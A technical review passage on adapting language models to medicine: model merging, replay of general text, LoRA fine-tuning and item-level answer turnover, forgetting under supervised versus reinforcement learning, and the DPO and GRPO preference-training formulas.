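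The team varied t by layer and type of weight. For the attention weights, which move information between tokens, t rose unevenly from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last. For the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, t fell from 1 to 0. For all other weights, t was 0.5. The team said this was meant to keep medical knowledge in the attention weights and general reasoning in the feed-forward weights. But t averages 0.5 for both kinds, and the team used the same settings throughout, so the results don't show whether this arrangement matters.

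The table shows the average score on five general benchmarks in German, then the score on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The other four test knowledge of many subjects, science at two levels of difficulty, and the ability to choose how an everyday description continues.

| Model | Average: parent | Trained only | Merged | Maths: parent | Trained only | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
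| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.4 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.2 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 44.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.3 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

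The study reports an average of 41.8 for the 3-billion-parameter parent model, but that model's five scores average 50.2, so this report uses 50.2. With that correction, all eight merged models still have higher averages than their parents, some by less than a point.

Training without merging also did little harm to the models' average scores, none of which fell by more than 1.1 points. But maths scores fell in seven of the eight models, and Qwen3 4B lost 13 points. Its average barely changed because it improved on other tests. Its score on everyday descriptions rose by almost four points, perhaps because it had just been trained on billions of words of German.

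Merging brought the maths scores back above the parent's in every model except the smallest and Qwen3 8B. The smallest could hardly do the problems anyway, and Qwen3 8B ended 2.6 points below its parent, a gap small enough to be chance.

Qwen2.5 7B gained almost 15 points on GSM8K, the only one of the five tests that requires several steps of working, after training on medical web pages. Those pages can't have taught it much arithmetic, so the parent model was probably losing marks for some other reason, such as its German or the way it laid out its answers. Some of the losses in the other models may have the same kind of cause, so the maths results may not reflect a loss and recovery of reasoning.

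### Sounding medical before knowing more

The checkpoints also show the order in which the models changed. At each one, the team measured knowledge with German multiple-choice medical questions. To measure the quality of longer answers, it had GPT-5-mini compare the model's replies to 216 medical prompts with the parent's. It then fitted a curve to each set of scores:

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

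Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level the score approaches, and τ determines how quickly it gets there. The score has made 90% of its gain when e^(−x/τ) = 0.1, at x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ.

Judged quality levelled off after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and knowledge after 3.5 billion. This difference in speed is uncertain. Two models' knowledge curves were too flat or noisy to use, and judged quality levelled off first in five of the other six (p = 0.06).

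Other measurements support the same order. GPT-5-mini's ratings of helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its ratings of factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training. The models' word choice, measured without a judge, had mostly settled after 1.9 billion tokens. So a model can start to sound like German medical texts well before it has learned most of what it will learn from them. A developer who stops training when the judge's preferences level off may release the model at that stage.

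Results on HealthBench were less encouraging. On 180 conversations in German, most of them machine-translated, only two of the eight merged models scored higher than their parents, and these two had the clearest gains in knowledge. Three of the four Qwen3 models scored lower than their parents, although all four had improved their average scores on the general benchmarks.

An earlier study by the same group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), shows other problems that a benchmark average can miss. The researchers trained and merged three models in much the same way. The merged Mistral 7B improved from 49.7% to 56.5% on medical questions, but it mixed languages in 207 of 216 written answers, compared with 12 for its parent. The merged Qwen2.5 7B didn't have this problem, and a judge preferred its answers to its parent's about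 two-thirds of the time. The merged 24-billion-parameter model gained three points on medical questions, but the judge preferred its parent's answers, so someone should read a merged model's answers before releasing it. This result doesn't show that merging fails in larger models, because Doll and colleagues had not tuned the merge for that size.

### Giving a clinical model the ability to follow instructions

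A developer can also merge a clinical model with a relative that has a skill it lacks. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* describes GatorTronLlama, which a University of Florida team made by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 282 billion tokens of research papers, guidelines and hospital notes. The team merged it with Meta's instruct version of the same model, trying nine ratios with SLERP and nine with the plain average

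θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_clinical + αθ_instruct

GatorTronLlama averaged 69.0% on medical questions, and the instruct model averaged 68.5%. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions such as a word limit, GatorTronLlama scored 22.4% and the instruct model scored 52.5%. The two models were then merged with SLERP, which interpolates between their weights. At t = 0.7, closer to the instruct model, the merged model scored 69.7% on medical questions and 51.7% on IFEval. At t = 0.4, its medical average was 70.4%, higher than that of either original model.

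Merging also took less time and data than fine-tuning. Producing nine merged models took 40 minutes on one processor and needed no training examples, while fine-tuning GatorTronLlama on 409,593 medical instructions took more than 18 hours on the same hardware.

GatorTronLlama's parent was a base model without Meta's instruction training, so its low IFEval score, which the paper presents as forgetting, reflects an ability the model never had. The merge added that ability rather than restoring it. This is useful to anyone who has trained a base model on hospital notes, but the Fraunhofer results are better evidence that merging can repair a loss. The GatorTronLlama team also compared merge ratios on the same benchmarks it reports, which probably makes the best ratios look slightly better than they are.

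The SLERP merge kept its advantage after further training. The team fine-tuned several models on five writing tasks, such as summarising radiology reports and listing a patient's problems, and the merge scored highest on all five. On radiology reports, it did as well with 64 examples as GatorTronLlama did with 256. The plain average did worse and came last on two tasks, but it used a different ratio (0.5 instead of 0.4), so the formula may not explain the gap. The scores mostly measure how closely the wording matches a reference, and no clinician checked whether the summaries were correct.

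### When merged adapters interfere

Merging can also bring back behaviour that a developer had trained a model to avoid. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two low-rank adapters for Qwen3-14B, one by continued pretraining on medical text and the other on medical instructions. The merged weights were

W_merged = W_base + αΔW_medical + (1 − α)ΔW_instruction

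where each ΔW is the change that one adapter makes to the original weights. As α increased, the model more often wrote out its reasoning when the prompt had told it to give only the final answer, and it followed instructions less well. The decline was uneven, so a developer could not predict the result at one ratio from the results at others. In a hospital system that expects a single diagnosis code, a page of visible reasoning could break the software that reads the answer.

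Zou attributes this to a conflict between the adapters in the last 6 to 10 layers of the network. A simpler explanation is that the formula weakens the instruction adapter as it strengthens the medical one. At α = 0.8, the instruction adapter has only a fifth of its original strength, which may be too little to keep the model's answers brief. The medical training data may also have contained worked reasoning, which the model learned to reproduce. The paper's most striking figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase in visible reasoning, comes from comparing the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of combining them.

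The experiment counted phrases such as "step by step" and did not assess whether the reasoning was sound. The result is a reason for developers to test merged adapters as they would a new model, but not evidence that medical training weakens reasoning.

One proposed remedy is to combine adapters according to the direction of their weight changes. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over plain averaging, and the angle between two adapters' changes was a poor guide to how well they would combine. However, the adapters improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, by only about half a percentage point, and gains on another set were similarly small. Because the gains were so small, the experiment could hardly have shown that one method preserves more of them than another.

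### Mixing general text into the training

Replay addresses the problem during training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) writes it as a second term in the loss, which for medical training gives

L_total = L_medical + λL_general

where λ sets how much the general text counts. A change that improves medical predictions but damages general ones now raises part of the loss, so the training tends to avoid it. In practice, developers often just mix general documents into the medical ones, and the proportion does the work of λ.

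Including a small amount of old training text in later training can help a model keep what it has learned. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), models that had learned facts from biographies kept much of that knowledge when only 10% of the later training text was old material. Keeping one biography for every person worked better than keeping two for half of them, so the replayed text should cover as broad a range of material as possible.

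Developers who lack the original training data can use the parent model to generate substitute text. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, such text prevented forgetting entirely. Replaying general text may also help the model learn the new subject. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research by Kotha and Liang in which replay made training on the target task up to twice as data-efficient.

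A test on medical guidelines was less successful. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, 2026) had other language models rewrite 178 official Brazilian guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers, then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the rewritten text. A single model wrote one version of this text, and four models wrote a larger version. The table compares training on medical text alone, training on equal parts medical and general text, and training only a low-rank adapter.

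| Training text | Method | Open questions on guidelines | Average of five other tests | IFEval (one of the five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parent | 27.9 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| One writing model | Medical text only | 66.3 | 66.9 | 75.8 |
| One writing model | Half general text | 65.6 | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| One writing model | Adapter | 65.2 | 62.8 | 68.6 |
| Four writing models | Medical text only | 86.3 | 64.1 | 69.3 |
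| Four writing models | Half general text | 80.0 | 64.3 | 69.3 |
| Four writing models | Adapter | 77.1 | 61.1 | 65.6 |

Replay recovered half a point of a two-point loss with the smaller training set. With the larger one, it lowered the score on the guidelines by six points and barely changed the scores on the other tests. The choice of general text may explain this. It was mostly English web pages, while four of the five tests were in Portuguese and the fifth measured instruction-following, which web pages don't teach.

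The adapter did worst on the other tests, even though developers often choose adapters hoping to preserve a model's abilities. Three of the five tests were medical, so the averages partly show that a model can get worse at other medical questions even as it learns guidelines.

In a test that bears more directly on reasoning, Abonizio and colleagues asked the models whether statements about the guidelines were true or false, and supplied relevant passages found by a keyword search. The parent model got 90.0% right. The model trained on text generated by four models got only 73.9%, slightly more than the 71.1% it got without the passages. It seems to have relied on its memory, or on a tendency to agree, even when given the evidence. Continued pretraining had increased the share of statements that models called true from 49.9% to 58.9%, although half were false.

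The same model used retrieved passages well on open questions, so the fault was not general. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts reversed it, raising the true-or-false score with passages to 95.3%. But a model that ignores a supplied guideline might also ignore an unusual fact in a patient's record, so developers should test for this after continued pretraining.

### How much general data to use

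Two other studies used training mixtures with at least 80% general data, but for supervised fine-tuning rather than next-word training. One of them used such a mixture only in its second stage.

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on 83% general and 17% medical examples. Meta has not released the examples it used for the original instruction training, so they tried to create similar ones. They collected 100,000 plausible requests by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it write the rest. They then had three models write three answers each to every request and score all nine, and kept the best. They compared the resulting collection with eight public collections of general examples. The table shows the best and worst of those eight.

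| General examples | MMLU Pro | GPQA (graduate-level science) | IFEval | MATH (hardest problems) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent, before training) | 46.7 | 4.9 | 81.0 | 23.3 | 39.0 |
| Reconstructed | 46.7 | 4.9 | 81.9 | 23.3 | 39.2 |
| Evol-Instruct (best public) | 45.8 | 4.6 | 82.5 | 22.3 | 38.8 |
| GenQA (worst public) | 43.3 | 4.5 | 80.4 | 15.4 | 35.9 |

With the same proportion of general examples in the training data, the model kept its maths score when one set was used and lost a third of it with another. The content of the general data therefore matters at least as much as the amount. The reconstructed examples included a lot of coding, maths and reasoning, while many public collections are mostly ordinary conversation.

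Ding and Wang did not train a model on the medical examples alone, so their study can't show how much forgetting replay prevented. They also report no medical scores, and a model that had learned almost nothing from the medical examples would have kept its general abilities too. This is a possibility because the training used a very low learning rate, which makes each change to the weights small.

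In *Doctor Sun*, Xue, Shao and colleagues (2025) used replay in a second stage of training. They fine-tuned a Chinese version of Llama 3.1 8B first on about 300,000 medical examples, then on 250,000 examples that were 80% general and 20% medical. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 40.1% after the first stage to 55.9% after the second. Over the same period, its score on a Chinese medical test rose from 37.1% to 41.5%, and its programming and general knowledge scores rose by one or two points.

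The medical score improved along with the reasoning score, which is encouraging. But Xue and colleagues don't give the parent model's scores, so we can't tell whether the second stage repaired damage from the first or taught the model something new. It may also have taught the model to answer in the form the test expects.

They tried several proportions of general and medical data in a related model that also accepts images. Trained on medical data alone, the model scored 1.9 on a general test of understanding images. With equal amounts of both at each of the two stages of training, it scored 52.6. The two versions scored 51.4% and 49.8% on a set of radiology questions with fixed answers, so adding general data lowered the radiology score only slightly. However, the model was learning to use images for the first time, so the low score on the general test reflects a failure to learn the skill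 rather than forgetting.

These results don't support any single proportion of general data. Even MedGemma 4B, whose continued pretraining used mostly general data, scored lower than its parent model on MMLU Pro. *Replay on Demand* (2026) avoids fixing the proportion by ranking general and specialist examples together and selecting from both during training, but it tests this on legal and German text, not medical text.

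### Testing causal reasoning after merging or replay

None of these medical studies tests whether merging or replay preserves causal reasoning. GSM8K problems require several steps, but every quantity in them follows from fixed rules. IFEval checks whether an answer has the right form, and MMLU Pro mixes recall with reasoning. BIG-Bench Hard includes a causal judgement task, but it is one of 23, and *Doctor Sun* reports only the overall score. The Fraunhofer team says it did not evaluate multi-step diagnostic reasoning.

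Merging may help, since it moves the weights back towards the parent, and the maths scores mostly recovered. But the HealthBench results show that a merged model can match its parent on general benchmarks and still do worse elsewhere.

A developer could check whether merging preserved causal reasoning by testing the parent model, the trained model before merging, and the merged model on METER and the drug-mechanism questions. If the trained model scores below the parent and the merged model doesn't, merging has repaired the loss. METER has enough questions at each level to detect a difference of about two points.

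Because merging takes minutes, the developer can also try several ratios and compare both the causal and medical scores. The developer should choose the ratio using half of the passages and report the final scores on the other half, so that a model doesn't reach patients because of a lucky result.

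## Fine-tuning on medical questions and worked reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as continued pretraining, but the training data are pairs of a question and a good answer, and the training software usually computes the loss only on the words of the answer.

The answer to an exam question may be a single letter, and many developers add a reasoning trace, the written working that leads to it. For the woman with aching thighs, a trace might start with her thyroid result, move to the symptoms it could explain, and end with treating the thyroid first.

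The loss weights every word of the trace equally, so a model can lower it both by learning which steps follow from the facts and by learning how doctors phrase their reasoning. Some traces are written by clinicians and others by stronger models. A developer can also have the parent model answer each question several times and keep the answers that reach the correct option, a method called rejection sampling. This filter keeps traces with faulty reasoning if they end on the correct option.

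Fine-tuning needs far less text than continued pretraining. For a comparison of methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, *Thesis Proposal* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2026) lists 2.4 billion words of raw medical text, 46 million words of questions with worked reasoning, and 4 million words of questions with plain answers. Training on the raw text takes about 50 times as much compute as training on the worked reasoning.

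### Low-rank adaptation

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers train low-rank adapters instead, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It adds a correction to each original weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. Training changes only A and B. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but when the rank r is 16, A and B together have 131,072, less than 1% as many.

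A condenses the numbers entering the layer into r numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the layer's output. B starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model. The constant α scales the correction. With r = 16, an α of 16 leaves BA unchanged, and an α of 64 multiplies it by four.

An adapter's low rank limits the variety of corrections it can make but not their size, and those corrections apply to every prompt, including those unrelated to medicine. It can therefore cause forgetting, as the one that Abonizio and colleagues trained on Brazilian guidelines did. The clearest advantage of an adapter is that a developer who has kept it separate can remove it and get the parent model back unchanged.

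### Five versions of one model

In *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, Agha and Anwar (2026) used LoRA to make five versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a general model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters. They tested the original model and all five versions on the same 2,450 questions from the text part of MedXpertQA.

Of the 30,058 candidate training examples, they first removed 4,015 that overlapped with test questions, because a model can memorise such material. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, deleted answer options from MedQA's training questions and asked models to fill them in. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reproduced 14.2% of the missing options before fine-tuning on those questions and 18.8% afterwards.

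The parent answered 1,072 questions correctly, and version B answered 1,021. It would be easy to assume that B had kept nearly everything and lost 51 questions. But B got 216 of the parent's 1,072 questions wrong, and got 165 right that the parent had missed. Agha and Anwar describe such changes with three measures:

- Retention is the share of the parent's correct answers that the new version also gets right: (1,072 − 216) ÷ 1,072 = 79.9%.
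- Acquisition is the share of the parent's wrong answers that the new version gets right: 165 ÷ 1,378 = 12.0%.
- Turnover is the share of all questions on which one model is right and the other is wrong: (216 + 165) ÷ 2,450 = 15.6%.

The overall score depends only on gains minus losses, here 165 − 216 = −51 questions, a drop of 2.08 percentage points. Turnover is gains plus losses. If B had gained 216 questions instead of 165, its score would have equalled the parent's, although 17.6% of the outcomes would have changed.

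| Version | Training material | Score | Retention | Acquisition | Turnover | Median answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | None | 43.76 | – | – | – | 3,103 |
| A | Short traces, some sources repeated up to eight times | 26.90 | 47.2 | 11.1 | 29.3 | 702 |
| B | 74% long traces by the parent, 26% clinical cases | 41.67 | 79.9 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 3,698 |
| C | As B, but in equal parts | 41.35 | 79.7 | 11.5 | 15.4 | 3,754 |
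| D | As B, but with α = 64 | 42.20 | 77.4 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 4,058 |
| E | Short traces by experts, no extra weight | 41.67 | 80.3 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 2,439 |

No fine-tuned version scored higher than the parent model. Versions B, C, D and E scored within 2.41 points of it, but each had at least 15% of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Version A gained new correct answers at about the same rate as B, C and E, but kept fewer than half of the parent's correct answers.

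The gains are weak evidence of learning. Each question has ten options, so random guessing would correctly answer 10% of the questions the parent model missed, and four of the five versions answered only 11% to 12% of them correctly.

Some turnover would also occur without any change in ability. A tiny change in the weights can change which of two closely matched options a model picks, or alter an early step in thousands of tokens of working. Suppose 30% of the questions are toss-ups for both models and the models agree on all the others. They would differ on half of the toss-ups, a turnover of 15%. Agha and Anwar trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much two runs of the same recipe differ.

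The ratio of losses to gains is more informative. B lost 1.3 questions for each one it gained, while A lost 3.7. Outside medicine, *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports an imbalance like A's. After fine-tuning on maths data, Qwen2 7B's score on the MATH problem set fell from 46.2% to 39.7%. The model went from right to wrong on about 9.1% of the problems, which implies that it went from wrong to right on only about 2.6%.

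Even if much of B's turnover is chance, it matters to a hospital that has already checked the parent's answers. On questions as hard as these, B gets wrong about one in five of those the parent answered correctly. On 500 questions from MedMCQA, an Indian medical exam set, B scored 2.2 points above its parent but still got 30 questions wrong that the parent had answered correctly.

### Why one version did so much worse

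Version A's training data came from nine sources. Agha and Anwar repeated some of them, so curated clinical cases appeared eight times and guideline text three times. Version A wrote less than a quarter as much as its parent model. It used the expected answer format in 12.0% of its responses, compared with 96.8% for the parent, and picked the first option more often (16.0% versus 10.6%).

Scoring errors probably don't explain the low score. Clinically qualified raters read 50 of A's answers that lacked the usual format, and in every case they agreed with the scoring program about which option the model had chosen.

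A may have lost the tendency to work through hard questions more than the ability to do so. On 500 MedQA questions, which are much easier for these models, A and B both scored 84.4%, and the parent scored 86.8%. A developer could test this explanation by prompting A to reason for longer, or by limiting the parent to about 700 tokens. Agha and Anwar report neither test.

Short training examples alone are unlikely to be the cause. Version E also trained on short traces, yet it wrote a median of 2,439 tokens and scored the same as B. But E's cases came from a different collection, so the comparison doesn't prove that the repetition was the cause.

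Long answers caused a different problem because Agha and Anwar stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. D reached that limit on 18.0% of the questions and the parent on 5.4%. Of the questions the parent answered correctly, D got 45.9% wrong when it reached the limit and 17.4% wrong when it did not. Excluding the questions on which either model reached the limit lowers D's turnover from 18.2% to 14.5%, close to that of the other three versions that scored near the parent.

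### Whether reasoning questions suffered more

MedXpertQA labels each question as testing mainly reasoning or mainly understanding. If fine-tuning weakened reasoning in particular, the new versions should have kept a smaller share of the parent's correct answers on reasoning questions than on understanding questions. All five did, by 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. The gap was largest in version A, which kept 45.3% of the parent's correct answers on reasoning questions and 53.8% on understanding questions (p = 0.026).

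However, this was one of 15 comparisons, because Agha and Anwar checked whether each of the five versions' retention varied by question type, medical task and body system. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. It raises the p-value here from 0.026 to 0.39, which is no evidence of a difference.

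The five versions' results all point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the versions share a parent model and a set of questions. If the parent had guessed correctly on some reasoning questions, every version would tend to lose those correct answers. Agha and Anwar also used early MedXpertQA results to design later versions, which makes all of the study's p-values less reliable.

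Every question in the study was medical, so it didn't measure general reasoning. The five versions also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one choice of training data. But Agha and Anwar have released all five, and the parent model is public too, so anyone with suitable hardware could run METER on the six models and compare them passage by passage.

### Learning from the model's own answers

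Forgetting may also depend on who wrote the training answers. Suppose an otherwise healthy adult has mild pneumonia, for which either amoxicillin or doxycycline is acceptable. The parent model recommends amoxicillin 50% of the time, doxycycline 10% of the time and an unsuitable drug the other 40%. Training the model only on its own acceptable answers moves it towards 83% amoxicillin and 17% doxycycline. Training it on answers from an expert who always prescribes doxycycline moves it towards 100% doxycycline.

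Both targets are medically correct, but the expert's is further from what the parent already does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance between a target q and the parent's probabilities p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(answer) log [q(answer) / p(answer)]

It is 0.51 for the parent's own filtered answers and 2.30 for the expert's. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the closest possible target that contains no wrong answers.

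The same applies to individual words. When the parent model gives one word a high probability but the training answer has another, the loss and the resulting change to the weights are both large. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* attributes forgetting to such conflicts, and its method reduces their influence on training.

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this. Throughout training, the model writes new answers, a rule scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the model learns from its own current output. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned each task through reinforcement learning with almost no change in its scores on six general tests, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered its general scores as it raised the score on the new task.

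In these experiments, the distance a trained model had moved from its parent on the new task predicted how much it forgot. The fit was good for language models (R² = 0.71) and very close for a small image-recognition network (R² = 0.96). When the team gave the small network the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model is trained to produce than on the training method.

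Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found larger differences. They trained models to answer general-knowledge questions, then tested them on other abilities, including maths, instruction-following and safety. The supervised training used correct answers written by a larger model.

| Model | Method | Gain on the new task | Average loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 11.1 | 38.5 |
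| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on the model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a lot when they collected the answers once, before training began, but most of the forgetting disappeared when it wrote new ones before each pass through the questions. They also found that distance from the parent model did not always predict forgetting, so the explanation in *RL's Razor* may be incomplete.

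The difference between old and fresh answers is relevant to version B because Agha and Anwar collected the parent's traces only once. B kept 79.9% of the parent's correct answers, and E, which learned from experts' text, kept 80.3%. The study therefore provides no evidence that using the parent's own traces helped B keep those answers, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

Training on worked reasoning may reduce forgetting. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that, in maths experiments, two Qwen2.5 models forgot most when trained on bare answers, less when trained on GPT-4o's worked reasoning, and least when trained on worked reasoning from a model that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning.

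*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found a matching trade-off inside a small Qwen model learning to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster but disrupted more of the model's existing circuits, which are groups of components that work together on a task.

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring each answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs only expert answers. The model answers a question without seeing the expert's answer, and training moves its word choices towards those it would make if shown that answer and asked to write its own.

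They tested this on medical questions with Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length. The training examples had answers but no worked reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the model's medical score from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Version A had similarly written less and scored lower. Self-distillation raised the score to 43.7% and kept the answers almost as long as before. However, it took about four times as long to train, and with a 3-billion-parameter model it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a chemistry test.

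### How much depends on the training settings

Reported losses from fine-tuning vary widely. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. One fine-tuned model solved 65.0% of maths problems, up from 40.6%, but stopped following instructions such as "write only in lowercase". *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that training base models to reason usually caused little forgetting and greatly improved maths and logic, although the models lost some general knowledge and more of their cultural knowledge.

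The learning rate may explain much of this variation. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated several of the experiments that had favoured reinforcement learning and self-distillation. Supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.0 point lower on tool use and kept 9.3 more points of general ability. In the experiment where Llama 3.1 8B had forgotten most, supervised fine-tuning with these settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

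The usual way of choosing settings hides this. Developers often try several and keep whichever gives the best score on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues did in their main self-distillation experiments. Joshi and colleagues instead maximised

(change in the new-task score) + (change in the average general score)

With this rule, scores on chemistry questions rose by 34.6 points and general scores fell by 1.4. Choosing by the chemistry score alone increased the gain to 36.8 points and the loss to 8.5.

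Careful settings did not always prevent a loss of general ability. On US bar exam questions, probably the tested task most similar to medical licensing questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 in general ability, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the general loss was limited to three points, supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. The source of the training answers may therefore still matter when the new task is far from what the model can already do.

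Most of the losses appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, a maths solution or a reply that followed instructions. Multiple-choice scores fell much less. METER is multiple-choice, so a developer who checks a clinical model only with METER could miss these losses. The developer should also have both models write answers to some of the passages without seeing the options.

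A developer can search for good settings with a moderate amount of computation. Joshi and colleagues used nine kinds of general test, but three of them (general knowledge, maths and refusing harmful requests) were enough to reach the same choices on every task. Starting with small batches and adjusting only the learning rate took four training runs instead of 21, and produced equally good settings for two of the three tasks. Joshi and colleagues did not test low-rank adaptation.

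A low learning rate also needs many more training steps. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that replaying earlier data makes a higher rate safe. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replays the model's own best answers to earlier prompts.

### Gains that carried over to other clinical tasks

Fine-tuning on one clinical task can improve performance on others. In *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025) trained four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) to decide whether a section of a clinical-trial report supports or contradicts a statement. They used rank-8 LoRA, with 500 examples for each prompt style. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, and the team kept only those with the correct verdict.

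Training on worked reasoning raised the models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 8 to 12 points, while training on verdicts alone lowered it by about 2.

Jullien and colleagues then tested the models on two tasks that were not in the training, MedNLI (statements about hospital notes) and deciding whether a patient qualifies for a trial. Across four models, four styles of reasoning prompt and two tasks, the score rose in 24 of 32 combinations, by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It never fell by more than 0.03, which could easily be chance with 400 questions per task.

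This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model only the patterns in its training examples. But the three tasks are closely related, since in each the model judges whether one piece of text fits another, and the researchers ran no tests outside medicine. Part of the gain on the trial reports also came from answering in the right format. With one prompt, a model without fine-tuning gave a valid verdict 70.6% of the time, while the fine-tuned models did so more than 97% of the time.

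On the trial reports, fine-tuning helped least with calculations that took several steps, raising the score by 0.047, compared with 0.117 on questions that mainly required finding the expected evidence in the text. In one example, one group of patients receives 0.04 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and another receives 0.01 mg, and the model must judge whether everyone in the first group gets a higher dose. The report gives no weights, so the model has to assume a plausible range. A patient of 40 kg in the first group would get 1.6 mg, and one of 150 kg in the second would get 1.5 mg, so the statement holds. Questions about what a treatment would change often require similar assumptions, because the patient's record rarely contains every fact needed to answer them.

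## Aligning a model with clinicians' decisions and preferences

Preference training is clinical alignment in the strict sense, because it works from judgements about answers and need not add any medical knowledge.

Two algorithms are common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns from scores.

### Learning from pairs of answers

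Each DPO training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The developer starts with two copies of the model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed, and training changes the other to lower this loss:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

Here π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference give to an answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained copy's ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the reference's ratio. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the trained copy closer to the reference.

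Suppose the prompt describes the woman with aching thighs, whose tests show an underactive thyroid. A clinician prefers an answer that recommends treating her thyroid over one that recommends only stopping the statin. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in square brackets becomes log 2 − log ½, or 1.39. With β = 0.3, the loss falls to 0.51.

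The loss would also be 0.51 if the preferred answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Probability would then move to answers outside the pair, and because the loss doesn't measure the quality of those answers, it can fall while the model gets worse.

### Learning from scores

In GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward r. The advantage of an answer is the distance of its reward from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

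A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For each word, it tries to increase

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

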